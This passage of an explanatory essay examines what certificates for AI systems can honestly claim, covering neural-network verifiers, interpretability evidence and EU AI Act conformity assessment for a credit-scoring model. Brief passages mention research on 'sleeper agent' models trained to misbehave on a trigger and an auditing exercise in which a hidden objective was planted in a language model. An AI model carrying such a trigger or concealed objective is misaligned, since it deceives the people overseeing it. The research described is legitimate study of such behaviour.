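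The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Third-placed PyRAT and Vibecheck had no such answers, α,β-CROWN had one and fourth-placed NeuralSAT had 94. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the people who set those problems had filtered out nearly all the cases with counterexamples, so a faulty verifier that approved everything would score just as well. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, and a certifier would do well to ask for one now.

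### The distance to language models

Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. Memory is one obstacle, because standard verifiers must hold the weights and their own working matrices on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the weights over two GPUs and reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. They then found that the adjustable slopes, rather than the weights, took up the most memory during branch-and-bound.

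More hardware wouldn't solve the problem of describing the inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens, and a verifier that can only query the model might have to try a fixed fraction of them. The verifier therefore needs a set of inputs with a structure it can exploit, such as all prompts that follow one template, which ordinary conversations lack.

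One possible shortcut is to train the model so that any change in its input changes its output by at most a fixed multiple. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues against this for language models. The limit becomes looser with every layer, and it also prevents the model from focusing sharply on a few relevant words, which it needs to do to follow a procedure step by step.

Researchers have started working on proofs about small language models from 2019, and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to certify models at the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2 through proofs about their inner workings. As of December 2026, a certificate claiming mathematical proof that a frontier language model behaves safely in open conversation would go far beyond what published methods can support.

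### Writing the property down

Even unlimited computing power would not solve the specification problem, which is how to express what people want as a formula. Some requirements are already close to formulas, such as "No change of up to 1/255 per pixel alters the answer" and "A higher income never raises the estimated risk". The second compares two runs of the same network, which the competition's standard file format couldn't express until a new version came out in 2026.

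"Fair" can be defined mathematically in several ways. Under one definition, the score must stay the same if only the applicant's sex changes. A verifier might prove this for the credit-scoring model, and a model that never receives the applicant's sex satisfies it automatically. Such a model could still refuse far more women than men if it penalises part-time work. Under another definition, the lender must refuse equal shares of women and men. This depends on the whole population of applicants, so a proof would need assumptions about who applies. Proving that a model meets either definition does not show that the definition is the right one for loans, which someone has to argue separately.

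"Harmless" is harder still, because nobody has a formula that separates harmful texts from harmless ones. A developer could train a second network to label texts as harmful and try to prove that the first never produces a text the second labels harmful. The second network's mistakes would then carry over to the proof.

The safeNLP problems in VNN-COMP show how much of a practical risk can be lost when it is expressed as a formula. They concern chatbots that fail to disclose that they are machines or give bad medical advice. The researchers generated paraphrases of a sentence, used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The verifier then checked whether a small network gave every point in the box the same label. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The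 proof also does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from networks to their effects on the world. The ACAS Xu proofs establish what advice the network gives for certain distances, angles and speeds, but not that two aircraft will miss each other. Proving that would also require a description of how aircraft move, how pilots respond to the advice and how wrong the sensors may be.

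David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues generalised this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can check. They argue that testing can't give enough assurance for systems that could cause a catastrophe, because tests may miss the dangerous situation. The guarantee could be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty. Instead of analysing the neural network itself, the verifier could check each plan or program the AI produces before anyone uses it.

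Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs work on fully specified systems of symbols, which the world is not. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a computer could deduce the consequences of an AI system's actions. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and that data is very hard to get. Dickson adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades and is puzzled that leading advocates of verification mostly dismiss them.

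Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Proofs about biological harm would take roughly "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists don't yet know what much of human RNA does. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. A developer that built only verified tools would also lose out to competitors that built generally capable AI.

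Supporters of verification accept many of these limits but still think proofs are worth pursuing. They expect AI to make attackers much stronger, which would make proofs more valuable, and to become much better at mathematics, which would make proofs easier to produce. A world model also doesn't have to be complete. It can be deliberately pessimistic, just as CROWN's straight lines enclose a neuron's output without following it exactly.

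This last reply is convincing for systems with well-understood physics and few variables, such as aircraft, but I doubt it works for a chatbot. A model of human conversation loose enough to include everything people might do with an answer would probably allow some harm after almost any answer, so the verifier could prove nothing. The objections about the world model therefore still apply to general-purpose AI, although the supporters' prediction that proofs would become easy to produce has largely come true.

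### Cheaper proofs for the surrounding software

In September 2026, Claude completed the first full computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the proof took 11 days of largely autonomous work and is 13 million lines long in the proof language Lean. A community project had been working on the same task since 2024.

In October, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs ran to 180 million lines. By comparison, experts needed 20 person-years to verify one program, the seL4 operating system kernel.

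The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding large numbers of generated inputs to small test programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude turned such tests into theorems and proved, for 239 of the programs, that no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. In the process, it found bugs that years of testing had missed.

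People can trust these proofs without trusting Claude. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a small checking program rejects any invalid step, so a model that makes things up has to try again. But the description of the computer must also be trusted. The 123-library proofs assume a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, while most servers use other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for a complete program on x86 processors, which are much more common. The security firm Zellic believes this proof is the first of its kind.

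The choice of property also matters. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about the technology but warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified", and that systems with that label can still have bugs. "Does not crash" is an unusually convenient property because it means nearly the same thing for every library and hardly anyone disputes that it is desirable.

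The lender's system might use one of these libraries to read the payslips that applicants upload. A proof could then show the compliance officer that a malformed file won't crash the library, provided the lender's version and computer match the ones in the proof. That would make the system around the credit-scoring model safer, but it would not show that the model scores the income on the payslip correctly.

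## Certifying that a model can be interpreted

An applicant refused a loan usually wants to know why, and neither an error rate of 8% nor a proof that a malformed payslip won't crash the software explains the refusal. The credit-scoring model is advertised as "certified interpretable", which suggests that an explanation is available, but the phrase could mean three things. The model may be simple enough for a person to read and work through by hand. The system may supply an explanation with each decision, although nobody can read the model itself. Or experts may have worked out what the network computes internally. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a certificate for one doesn't support the others.

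### What the AI Act requires

Two articles of the EU's AI Act deal with interpretation. Both apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes credit scoring of individuals. *Article 13* requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a lender that uses credit scoring.

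The provider must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must describe any features that help explain the output and give information that helps the lender interpret it, but only "where applicable". They must always describe the measures for human oversight, including technical measures that make the output easier to interpret.

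The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system "to correctly interpret" its output, taking into account the tools and methods available. These people must also be able to notice malfunctions, override the output and stop the system, and they must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

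Neither article names an explanation method or sets a minimum fidelity (how closely an explanation matches what the model does). It is also unclear whether interpreting an output requires knowing its causes. If the model gives an applicant a score of 0.07, a loan officer could correctly interpret this as "about 7 in 100 applicants with this score fail to repay" without knowing which inputs produced it. A provider could therefore argue that a table of scores and default rates is enough. But Article 14 also requires overseers to be able to detect anomalies, and an officer who sees only the table has little chance of noticing that the model has misread one applicant's debts.

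Applicants have a separate right under the European Commission's *Article 86* to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that significantly affect them. The lender, as the deployer, owes them this explanation and can't meet the duty just by pointing to the software company's certificate.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) expects compliance tests to range from simple checklists to experiments. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether loan officers who oversee a scoring system know that they tend to trust it too much. In an experiment, the auditor might slip 50 wrong scores into a day's applications and count how many the officers catch. Officers could pass the checklist after reading one training slide and still miss most of the wrong scores.

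### What the standards add

Europe's standards bodies are drafting EN 18229 to fill in some of the detail. In December 2025, the Spanish AI agency, AESIA (2025), still described the first part of EN 18229 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, but the May 2026 draft of that part, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers only logging.

Under this draft, a system must automatically record events such as changes in its inputs, performance or security status. The records should let the provider or an authority reconstruct how the system was working, check that it stayed within its intended purpose, and spot situations where it poses a risk. The provider decides how much to record based on the possible harms. If a harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm. Such a log might show that version 4.2 gave an applicant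 a score of 0.07 on 3 March, but not why the model produced that score.

Transparency has moved to a second part of EN 18229, according to CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The third part, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers human oversight and has clauses on testing for automation bias, training overseers and helping them interpret outputs. A provider that advertises conformity with "EN 18229" would therefore need to specify which part, because a system could follow the logging rules even if no one could interpret it.

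The technical specification on explainability, TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), offers guidance and definitions but sets no criteria for passing. Under its definitions, an explanation can be either a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, or a "justification", which gives information sufficient to choose that decision without assuming anything about what affected it. The distinction matters a great deal for certificates. Suppose a network refuses an applicant because of a short employment history, but the applicant has also missed four payments. "You missed four payments" would be a sensible justification, but fixing the missed payments might not change the decision.

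The specification allows explanations for end users to be less faithful to the system's inner workings if that makes them easier to understand. That can be reasonable when a user needs to know what to do next, but a certifier should state which kind of explanation it examined.

IEEE 7001, a standard from an association of engineers, defines measurable levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. The levels mainly concern what information each group gets, so a system could reach a high level with explanations that don't closely match its calculations.

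### Models that people can read

Some credit models fit on a card, and nobody needs a separate explanation of their decisions because the card is the whole model. For example, a lender could add two points for each payment missed in the past year and one point if debts exceed 40% of income, subtract one point after five years in the same job, and refuse anyone with four points or more. An applicant with two missed payments, high debts and six years in the same job has four points and is refused. With only one missed payment, the applicant would have two points and get the loan.

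ISO/IEC calls this property intrinsic interpretability and requires that people can understand the model's structure, not just access it. Publishing millions of weights wouldn't normally be enough. A related property, simulatability, means that people can work out the model's output by applying its criteria in their heads. A certifier can test this by giving loan officers the card and 100 applications and comparing their answers with the software's.

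A model of a readable type can still be too large to read. *The coming of age of interpretable and explainable machine learning models* (Lisboa, Saralajew and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey that counts decision trees, rules and linear models as easy to understand, but only at "human-reasonable sizes". A tree with 10,000 branches is about as unreadable as a neural network. A small model can also have unreadable inputs. If one line of the card is "add the credit bureau's risk score", and the bureau calculates that score with a neural network, the lender's card still depends on an unreadable model, run by another company.

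Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, is the best-known advocate of readable models for high-stakes decisions. According to Lisboa and colleagues, she objects that post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has made its decision, are often unreliable and can mislead people. If a simple explanation agreed with the network on every application, the lender could use the explanation as its model and discard the network. If it disagrees on some applications, it is wrong about what the network does there, and the applicant cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

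One objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate. This is hard to dispute for photographs or free text, where no short list of rules comes close to the accuracy of a large network. Another objection is that a legally useful explanation need not involve reading the model. Lisboa and colleagues discuss work by Finale Doshi-Velez and others, who argue that such an explanation should focus on how much each input affected the decision. A separate explanation system can provide this. Providers also have a commercial objection, since a competitor could copy a readable model from its card.

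The argument that neural networks are more accurate is much weaker for credit scoring than for photographs. The credit-scoring model's inputs are a few dozen named figures, and the lender can run a scorecard and the network on the same 10,000 past loans. If the scorecard makes about as many mistakes as the network, the lender gains no accuracy by using a model it can't read. A certifier could reasonably ask for this comparison before spending time on explanations of the network.

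### How a useless explanation gets 95%

The software company can't call its network readable, so it might try to certify the explanations. A common method is to train a small, readable model to imitate the network and use the small model's rules as the explanation. Fidelity is then the share of cases in which the small model and the network reach the same decision.

Suppose the network refuses 500 of 10,000 applicants. A rule that approves everyone agrees with the network on the other 9,500, so it has a fidelity of 95%, even though it explains none of the refusals.

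The table compares this rule with two invented alternatives. The cautious rule refuses 400 of the 500 applicants the network refuses, plus 200 the network accepts. The broad rule refuses 450 of the 500, plus 500 the network accepts.

| Explanatory rule | Overall fidelity | Share of the network's refusals it reproduces | Share of its own refusals that match the network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 95% | 0% | It refuses nobody |
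| Cautious rule | 97% | 80% | 67% |
| Broad rule | 94.5% | 90% | 47% |

Overall, the cautious rule is only two points better than the useless one, and the broad rule is worse than both, although it reproduces nine out of ten refusals. A certifier should therefore report fidelity on refusals separately, giving both the share of the model's refusals that the rule reproduces and the share of the rule's predicted refusals that match the model's. With only 500 refusals, the Hoeffding margin is about 5.5 percentage points, so the certifier could claim with 95% confidence only that the cautious rule reproduces at least 74.5% of refusals.

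Even complete agreement wouldn't show that the rule relies on the same factors as the network. If nearly all low-income applicants live in the same few postcodes, a rule based on postcodes could reproduce refusals that the network bases on income. An applicant who believed the rule might consider moving house, even though moving wouldn't change the network's decision. ISO/IEC's "behavioural accuracy" has the same limitation, because it compares the outcomes an explanation leads to with the system's decisions, not with the reasons behind them.

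### Testing explanations by experiment

A certifier can test an explanation of a model's decision by changing the model's inputs. Suppose an explanation names missed payments as the main cause of a refusal. The certifier replaces that applicant's number of missed payments with the number from a randomly chosen applicant, keeps the other inputs the same, and runs the model again. The certifier repeats this many times, then does the same for every other input. If the explanation is right, replacing the missed payments should change the score most. The example certificate in which explanations "name the most influential input in at least 95 of 100 refusals" would need a test like this.

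The result depends on how the tester replaces the values. A network needs a number for every input, so the tester can't leave one out. Random replacements can create unrealistic applicants, such as someone with no income who repays €2,000 a month. The training data contained no such people, so the network's scores for them may have little to do with its scores for real applicants. Two certifiers who use different replacements could name different inputs as the most influential, so the certificate has to specify the replacement method.

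Another experiment measures whether people learn anything about the network from the explanations. Two groups of loan officers study the same past applications and the network's decisions, but only one group sees the explanations. Both groups then predict the network's decisions on new applications, without explanations. If the group that saw explanations gets 80% right and the other gets 65%, the explanations probably conveyed something true about the network. If both get 65%, the explanations may still have made officers more confident without making them more accurate, which is worse than having no effect.

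The new applications should include as many refusals as acceptances. With the lender's normal mix, an officer who always predicts "accept" would get 95% right. The tester also needs enough officers, since predictions by the same person aren't independent.

### What feature attribution can't tell an applicant

The most widely used explanations of tabular models are feature attributions, which assign each input a positive or negative contribution to the output. SHAP, a popular method, takes the difference between an applicant's score and the average score in a comparison group and divides it among the inputs. If the average risk score is 0.05 and the applicant's is 0.12, SHAP might attribute +0.05 to missed payments, +0.03 to debts and −0.01 to income, which add up to the difference of 0.07.

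Adding up in this way is called completeness. SHAP also has a property called linearity: if a model just adds together a separate function of each input, the attribution for an input depends only on that input's function. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that any method with both properties can be no better than guessing at some questions that users care about.

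Suppose two models use only income, and both give an applicant who earns €30,000 a risk of 0.10. Near €30,000, risk falls as income rises in the first model and increases in the second. The models also differ at incomes far from €30,000, but both have an average risk of 0.06. Because income is the only input, completeness requires its attribution to be 0.10 − 0.06, or +0.04, in both models. The applicant gets the same explanation from each and can't tell whether earning more would lower the risk.

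The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a user looks only at the attribution and has to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near one applicant, such as "risk rises with income" and "risk falls with income". Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognising one behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognising the other. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

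specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Ignoring the attribution and flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit. The proof fixes the model's behaviour near the applicant and changes it elsewhere until the attribution has any desired value. This requires a comparison group with some members far from the applicant, and a model flexible enough to change in one region without changing in another. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but purely linear models aren't.

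Because this is a worst-case result, and real networks are not built to fool anyone, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks. They trained ten on each of eight standard datasets and tested the attributions on 20 examples per network. SHAP and a similar method, Integrated Gradients, did little better than guessing at determining whether raising an input would raise the output and at identifying inputs that hardly mattered. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the example sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing.

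A lender can avoid the problem by rerunning a refused application with incomes of €31,000, €32,000 and so on, and telling the applicant the first income at which the network would have accepted it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated queries once someone has defined exactly what the user wants to know. Certifiers can easily check these statements by entering the changed application. But each statement covers only the change that was tested, so an applicant who is told "You would have been accepted with an income of €34,000" doesn't learn whether paying off a credit card would have worked too.

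### Different methods and different versions

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and eight predictive models, and found that the methods often disagreed. Practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. A provider could therefore try all six and submit the most convenient explanations. The certifier should fix the method in advance, as it does the permitted error rate.

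Explanations from the same method can change when the provider retrains the model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) simulated 10,000 applications to a lender, each with five related kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated inputs. They trained 25 versions of a decision-tree model, changing only the random choices made in training, and used SHAP to find the top reason for each refusal. For 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason differed between versions. Salary and bonus contain much of the same information, so one version relies more on salary and another more on bonus.

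SHAP may still describe each version faithfully, and within one fixed version the top reason doesn't switch. But if the software company retrains every quarter, an applicant might hear in March that the problem was salary and in June that it was the bonus. Caraker and colleagues got stable reasons by averaging attributions over all 25 versions, with income inputs tied in 12.3% of cases. However, the average describes the 25 versions together, and the applicant may want to know about the one that refused them.

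The problem doesn't affect every lender. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, an American lender. Some inputs were correlated, but one input in each correlated pair clearly mattered more than the other. A certifier would need to test the software company's own model, which it could do by asking for several retrained versions.

Caraker and colleagues also argue that Article 13 obliges providers to disclose this instability. They cite a provision on circumstances that may affect a system's accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. The next provision, on circumstances that may lead to risks to fundamental rights, seems a better fit, since a misleading reason for a refusal could prevent an applicant from challenging it.

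### Understanding the inside of a network

Explaining a model's decisions one at a time doesn't rule out surprises in the next one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope to do better by working out the algorithm a network has learned. If they succeeded with the credit-scoring model, they might find the odd combination of income, debt and employment that earns an excellent score, even if no test case contained it.

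For language models, researchers often start by looking for recognisable concepts in the network's internal numbers. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to detect one chosen concept, such as whether a text is in French. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the numbers in one layer as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers don't choose these features in advance, but try to work out afterwards what each one represents. A crosscoder does the same for several layers at once.

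*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how much such a dictionary leaves out. The researchers took a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories, replaced its internal numbers with the crosscoder's reconstruction, and checked how much worse it became at predicting text. A score of 1 means no loss, and 0 means the model did as badly as it did with the whole component they were studying switched off. The average score was above 0.9 in the first layer but only 0.13 in the last.

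The features also interact, so studying each one separately gives an incomplete account. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, an ordinary crosscoder retained 10% of the performance of its full reconstruction. One of the crosscoders they trained with a penalty on interactions retained 63%. A stronger penalty concentrated even more of the computation in single features, but made the full reconstruction much less accurate. The lender's choice between a readable model and an accurate one therefore also applies to descriptions of a model.

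Encouragingly, features that interacted strongly formed groups with related meanings. In early experiments, the researchers also found significant interactions in "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, so the measure might eventually help certifiers spot them. For now, the errors are too large to support any useful guarantee about a whole language model.

### Proofs as a test of understanding

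It's hard to judge whether experts have understood a network, because a wrong account can sound convincing. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) gives an example involving networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two rotations of a tetrahedron. One research team concluded that these networks use one algorithm, and a later team studied the same kind of network and argued for a different one. Since experts can disagree about even a toy network, a certifier should test an expert's account of a large one before accepting it.

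*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing how well someone understands a network by the length of a proof about its accuracy. Anyone can prove how accurate a network is by running it on every possible input, which takes a huge amount of computation but no understanding. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to skip most of that computation. The shorter the proof, and the closer the accuracy it guarantees is to the true accuracy, the better the understanding behind it.

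Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 17 million. Running each network on all of them took roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

The researchers then worked out how the networks did it. Each network gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number with the most weight to the output. The order of the four numbers hardly matters. A proof that used part of this explanation, and checked only inputs with at most three different numbers, guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. It needed about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than checking every input. A proof that relied more heavily on the explanation needed about 2 million operations but guaranteed only 70.2%.

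The networks were still right 99.92% of the time. The guarantees fell because the account left out small irregularities in the weights. A proof has to allow for the unexplained irregularities combining in the worst possible way, but in practice they mostly cancel out or do nothing. Gross and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle to larger networks, where the worst cases from one component feed into the next and the guarantee soon becomes useless.

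*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general test for accounts of how a network works, whatever method produced them. A program calculates a worst-case accuracy from the weights and the account, so a certifier could check the account without relying on the expert's reputation. In 2026, *Interactions between crosscoder features* described how to build such proofs from a crosscoder instead of writing each one by hand. The resulting bounds were informative for single components of the story-writing model but not for the whole model.

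In 2025 Anthropic tried another kind of test, in which one group of researchers trained a hidden objective into a language model and teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it. Because the organisers knew the answer, they could tell whether a team had succeeded, which is impossible with an ordinary model. A certifier could use exercises like this to compare auditors or tools. But a team that finds a planted objective may miss one that arose by accident and leaves different traces. In a real audit, the auditors also have no known answer to check against, so they can't tell when to stop looking. Outside certifiers rarely get access to the weights either.

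### What a certifier could sign today

A certifier could already certify that a small scorecard is readable by listing its rules and inputs, confirming that the software follows them, and reporting how often loan officers reached the same result by hand. The software company's network has millions of weights and would fail the same assessment.

The company could get a certificate that its system supplies an explanation with each refusal, but this would mean little unless someone tested the explanations. A more useful certificate might state that version 4.2 of the system tells each refused applicant the smallest income increase that would have led to acceptance, if one exists within a stated range. A laboratory could check this by rerunning the network on 3,000 random refusals, testing incomes at €100 intervals across that range. If it found no errors, it could conclude with 95% confidence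 that the error rate is below 0.1%. The certificate would also have to state that it covers only changes to income.

No certifier could honestly certify that experts understand the internal computation of a large language model. The strongest evidence covers networks that pick the largest of four numbers, and even for these, the short proofs guaranteed less accuracy than the networks had. A certifier could state that named experts examined a particular model with particular tools and found no hidden objective. A buyer should treat that statement as the result of a search, and ask how often the same experts find objectives that someone has planted.

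## Certifying compliance with the EU AI Act

When the software company advertises its credit-scoring model as "certified compliant", a European lender will probably take that to mean it complies with the AI Act. The Act's procedure for showing compliance ends with a signed declaration and a CE marking. For a credit-scoring model, the company carries out the whole procedure itself, without an outside body, so in ISO's vocabulary the result is a declaration, not a certificate.

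### From classification to the CE marking

The company must first determine whether its system is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. One listed use is evaluating people's creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, except to detect financial fraud. A system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk and does only a minor task, such as reformatting application data. This exception never applies to systems that profile people, as a credit-scoring system does. The Commission released draft guidelines on classification in 2026. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a note from an Irish law firm, they cover the thresholds and the role of human oversight, among other things.

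A high-risk system must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, on risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of these requirements are broad. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't specify whether an error rate of 8% would be appropriate for decisions on consumer loans.

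Article 17 also requires the company to run a quality management system, with written policies and procedures for designing, testing and documenting its systems, managing data, monitoring the systems after sale, reporting serious incidents and assigning accountability to staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It confirms that a company can scale these procedures to its size, as long as they are rigorous enough to make its systems comply.

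The evidence goes into the technical documentation. For the credit-scoring model, this file would describe the system's purpose, how engineers designed and trained it, where the loan records came from, how testers measured its accuracy and which risks remain. It must include dated and signed test reports. Under the Omnibus, small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" can use a simplified form.

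The system then undergoes a conformity assessment. If it passes, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity, which identifies the system, states that it complies with the Act and lists any harmonised standards the provider relied on. The provider is solely responsible for the declaration and must keep it for ten years. The provider then applies the CE marking, which can be digital for software if users can easily get to it. If a notified body carried out the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. The credit-scoring model's marking would have no number, so the compliance officer can tell that the provider assessed the system itself.

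Before selling the system, the provider must also register it in an EU database. For credit scoring, the entry is public and includes a copy of the declaration and the instructions for use. The compliance officer can therefore check, without asking, which standards the provider relied on.

The lender also has duties, including assessing how the system might affect applicants' fundamental rights. It can become the provider, for instance by putting its own name on the model or modifying it substantially, and is then responsible for the conformity assessment. The Omnibus then obliges the software company to disclose known limitations and failure modes, give the lender access for testing, and hand over enough documentation for the lender to assess compliance.

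### Who assesses which system

The Act has two assessment procedures of its own, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* describes. One is internal control, in which the provider carries out the whole assessment. In the other, a notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation.

Internal control consists of three checks, set out in Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, an online copy of the Act's text. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that its design, development and monitoring of the system are consistent with that documentation.

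One employee of the software company could do all of this at a desk. Annex VI does not require the company to repeat a test or to have someone outside the development team read the file. Suppose the documentation reports that 8% of decisions on 10,000 past loans were wrong. A conscientious employee would ask whether those loans resemble the applications the lender will receive, but an employee who never asked would still have followed the procedure.

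The notified-body procedure in Annex VII is much closer to what most people understand by "certified". The notified body reviews the quality management system, examines the technical documentation and can demand more evidence or tests. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate and then audits the company periodically.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring, exam marking and most other uses in Annex III | The provider |
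| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product names, often a notified body |

Providers in seven of the eight areas of Annex III, such as companies that sell credit scoring, assess themselves whether or not standards exist. In the eighth area, biometrics, a provider such as a company that sells face recognition must use a notified body if there are no harmonised standards or equivalent Commission rules for the requirements.

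According to the Act's recitals, the legislators limited third-party assessment, at least for the first phase, because professional certifiers have most of their experience in product safety and the risks of AI systems are different. That is a fair description of the certifiers, but it doesn't make the provider a better judge, because a company that has spent two years building a model has a strong interest in finding that it complies.

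Supporters of self-assessment can point to enforcement after sale, but it deters providers only if someone notices the fault. Authorities can demand the technical documentation, and a provider that breaks its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. However, an applicant refused by a faulty model cannot see that other applicants with the same income got a better score.

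The Act, as reproduced on Springlex, lets the Commission move any of the other seven areas to all or part of the notified-body procedure without a new law. The Commission must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

AI in regulated products is assessed under the law that covers the product. The Omnibus makes clear that a manufacturer doesn't have to involve a notified body just because its product contains a high-risk AI system. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. They keep this option only if they also apply standards, or equivalent rules from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. Machinery is now outside most of the Act, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

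### What a notified body may assess

A company becomes a notified body when a national authority has checked its independence and competence, designated it and notified the Commission, which publishes a list of notified bodies. The designation covers only certain kinds of AI system, described by codes that the European Union added to the Act in 2026. Eleven codes stand for product laws, such as those on medical devices, and three stand for biometric systems. Another eight describe the technology, and authorities combine these with a product or biometric code.

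The credit-scoring model would fit the technology code for "AI systems that process structured data". But it isn't biometric or part of a regulated product, so authorities have no code for designating a notified body to assess it. An inspection company can still test the model under a private scheme and issue a certificate. That certificate might contain better evidence than the provider's own assessment, but it wouldn't replace that assessment, and the company would mislead customers by describing the model as "certified under the AI Act".

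Notified bodies may be scarce at first for the systems that do need them. According to the Omnibus's recitals, member states were late in setting up their authorities and conformity assessment frameworks. As a stopgap, bodies already notified under product laws can assess AI in the products those laws cover, if their independence and competence have already been checked against the Act's criteria. These bodies must apply for designation under the Act itself by 28 January 2028.

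### The new dates

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union said the main reasons were that the standards and the national authorities weren't ready. In December 2026, a claim that the credit-scoring model complies with the high-risk rules is therefore about duties that won't apply for another year.

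Some models may never have to go through the procedure. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to the Omnibus's recitals, the relevant date is when the provider sold the first unit of that type and model. If the software company sells one copy of version 4.2 in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to other lenders for years without a conformity assessment. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but a private lender's supplier has no such deadline.

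This gives companies an incentive to launch before the deadline and then leave the design alone. It is hard to say how much a provider can retrain a model before its design has changed significantly, and the same question arises for models that have been assessed. The compliance officer should at least ask when the software company first sold the version on offer.

### How a standard creates a presumption

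A provider that assesses its own system has to decide what level of accuracy is "appropriate" and what counts as "sufficiently" transparent. Harmonised standards are supposed to give it more definite criteria.

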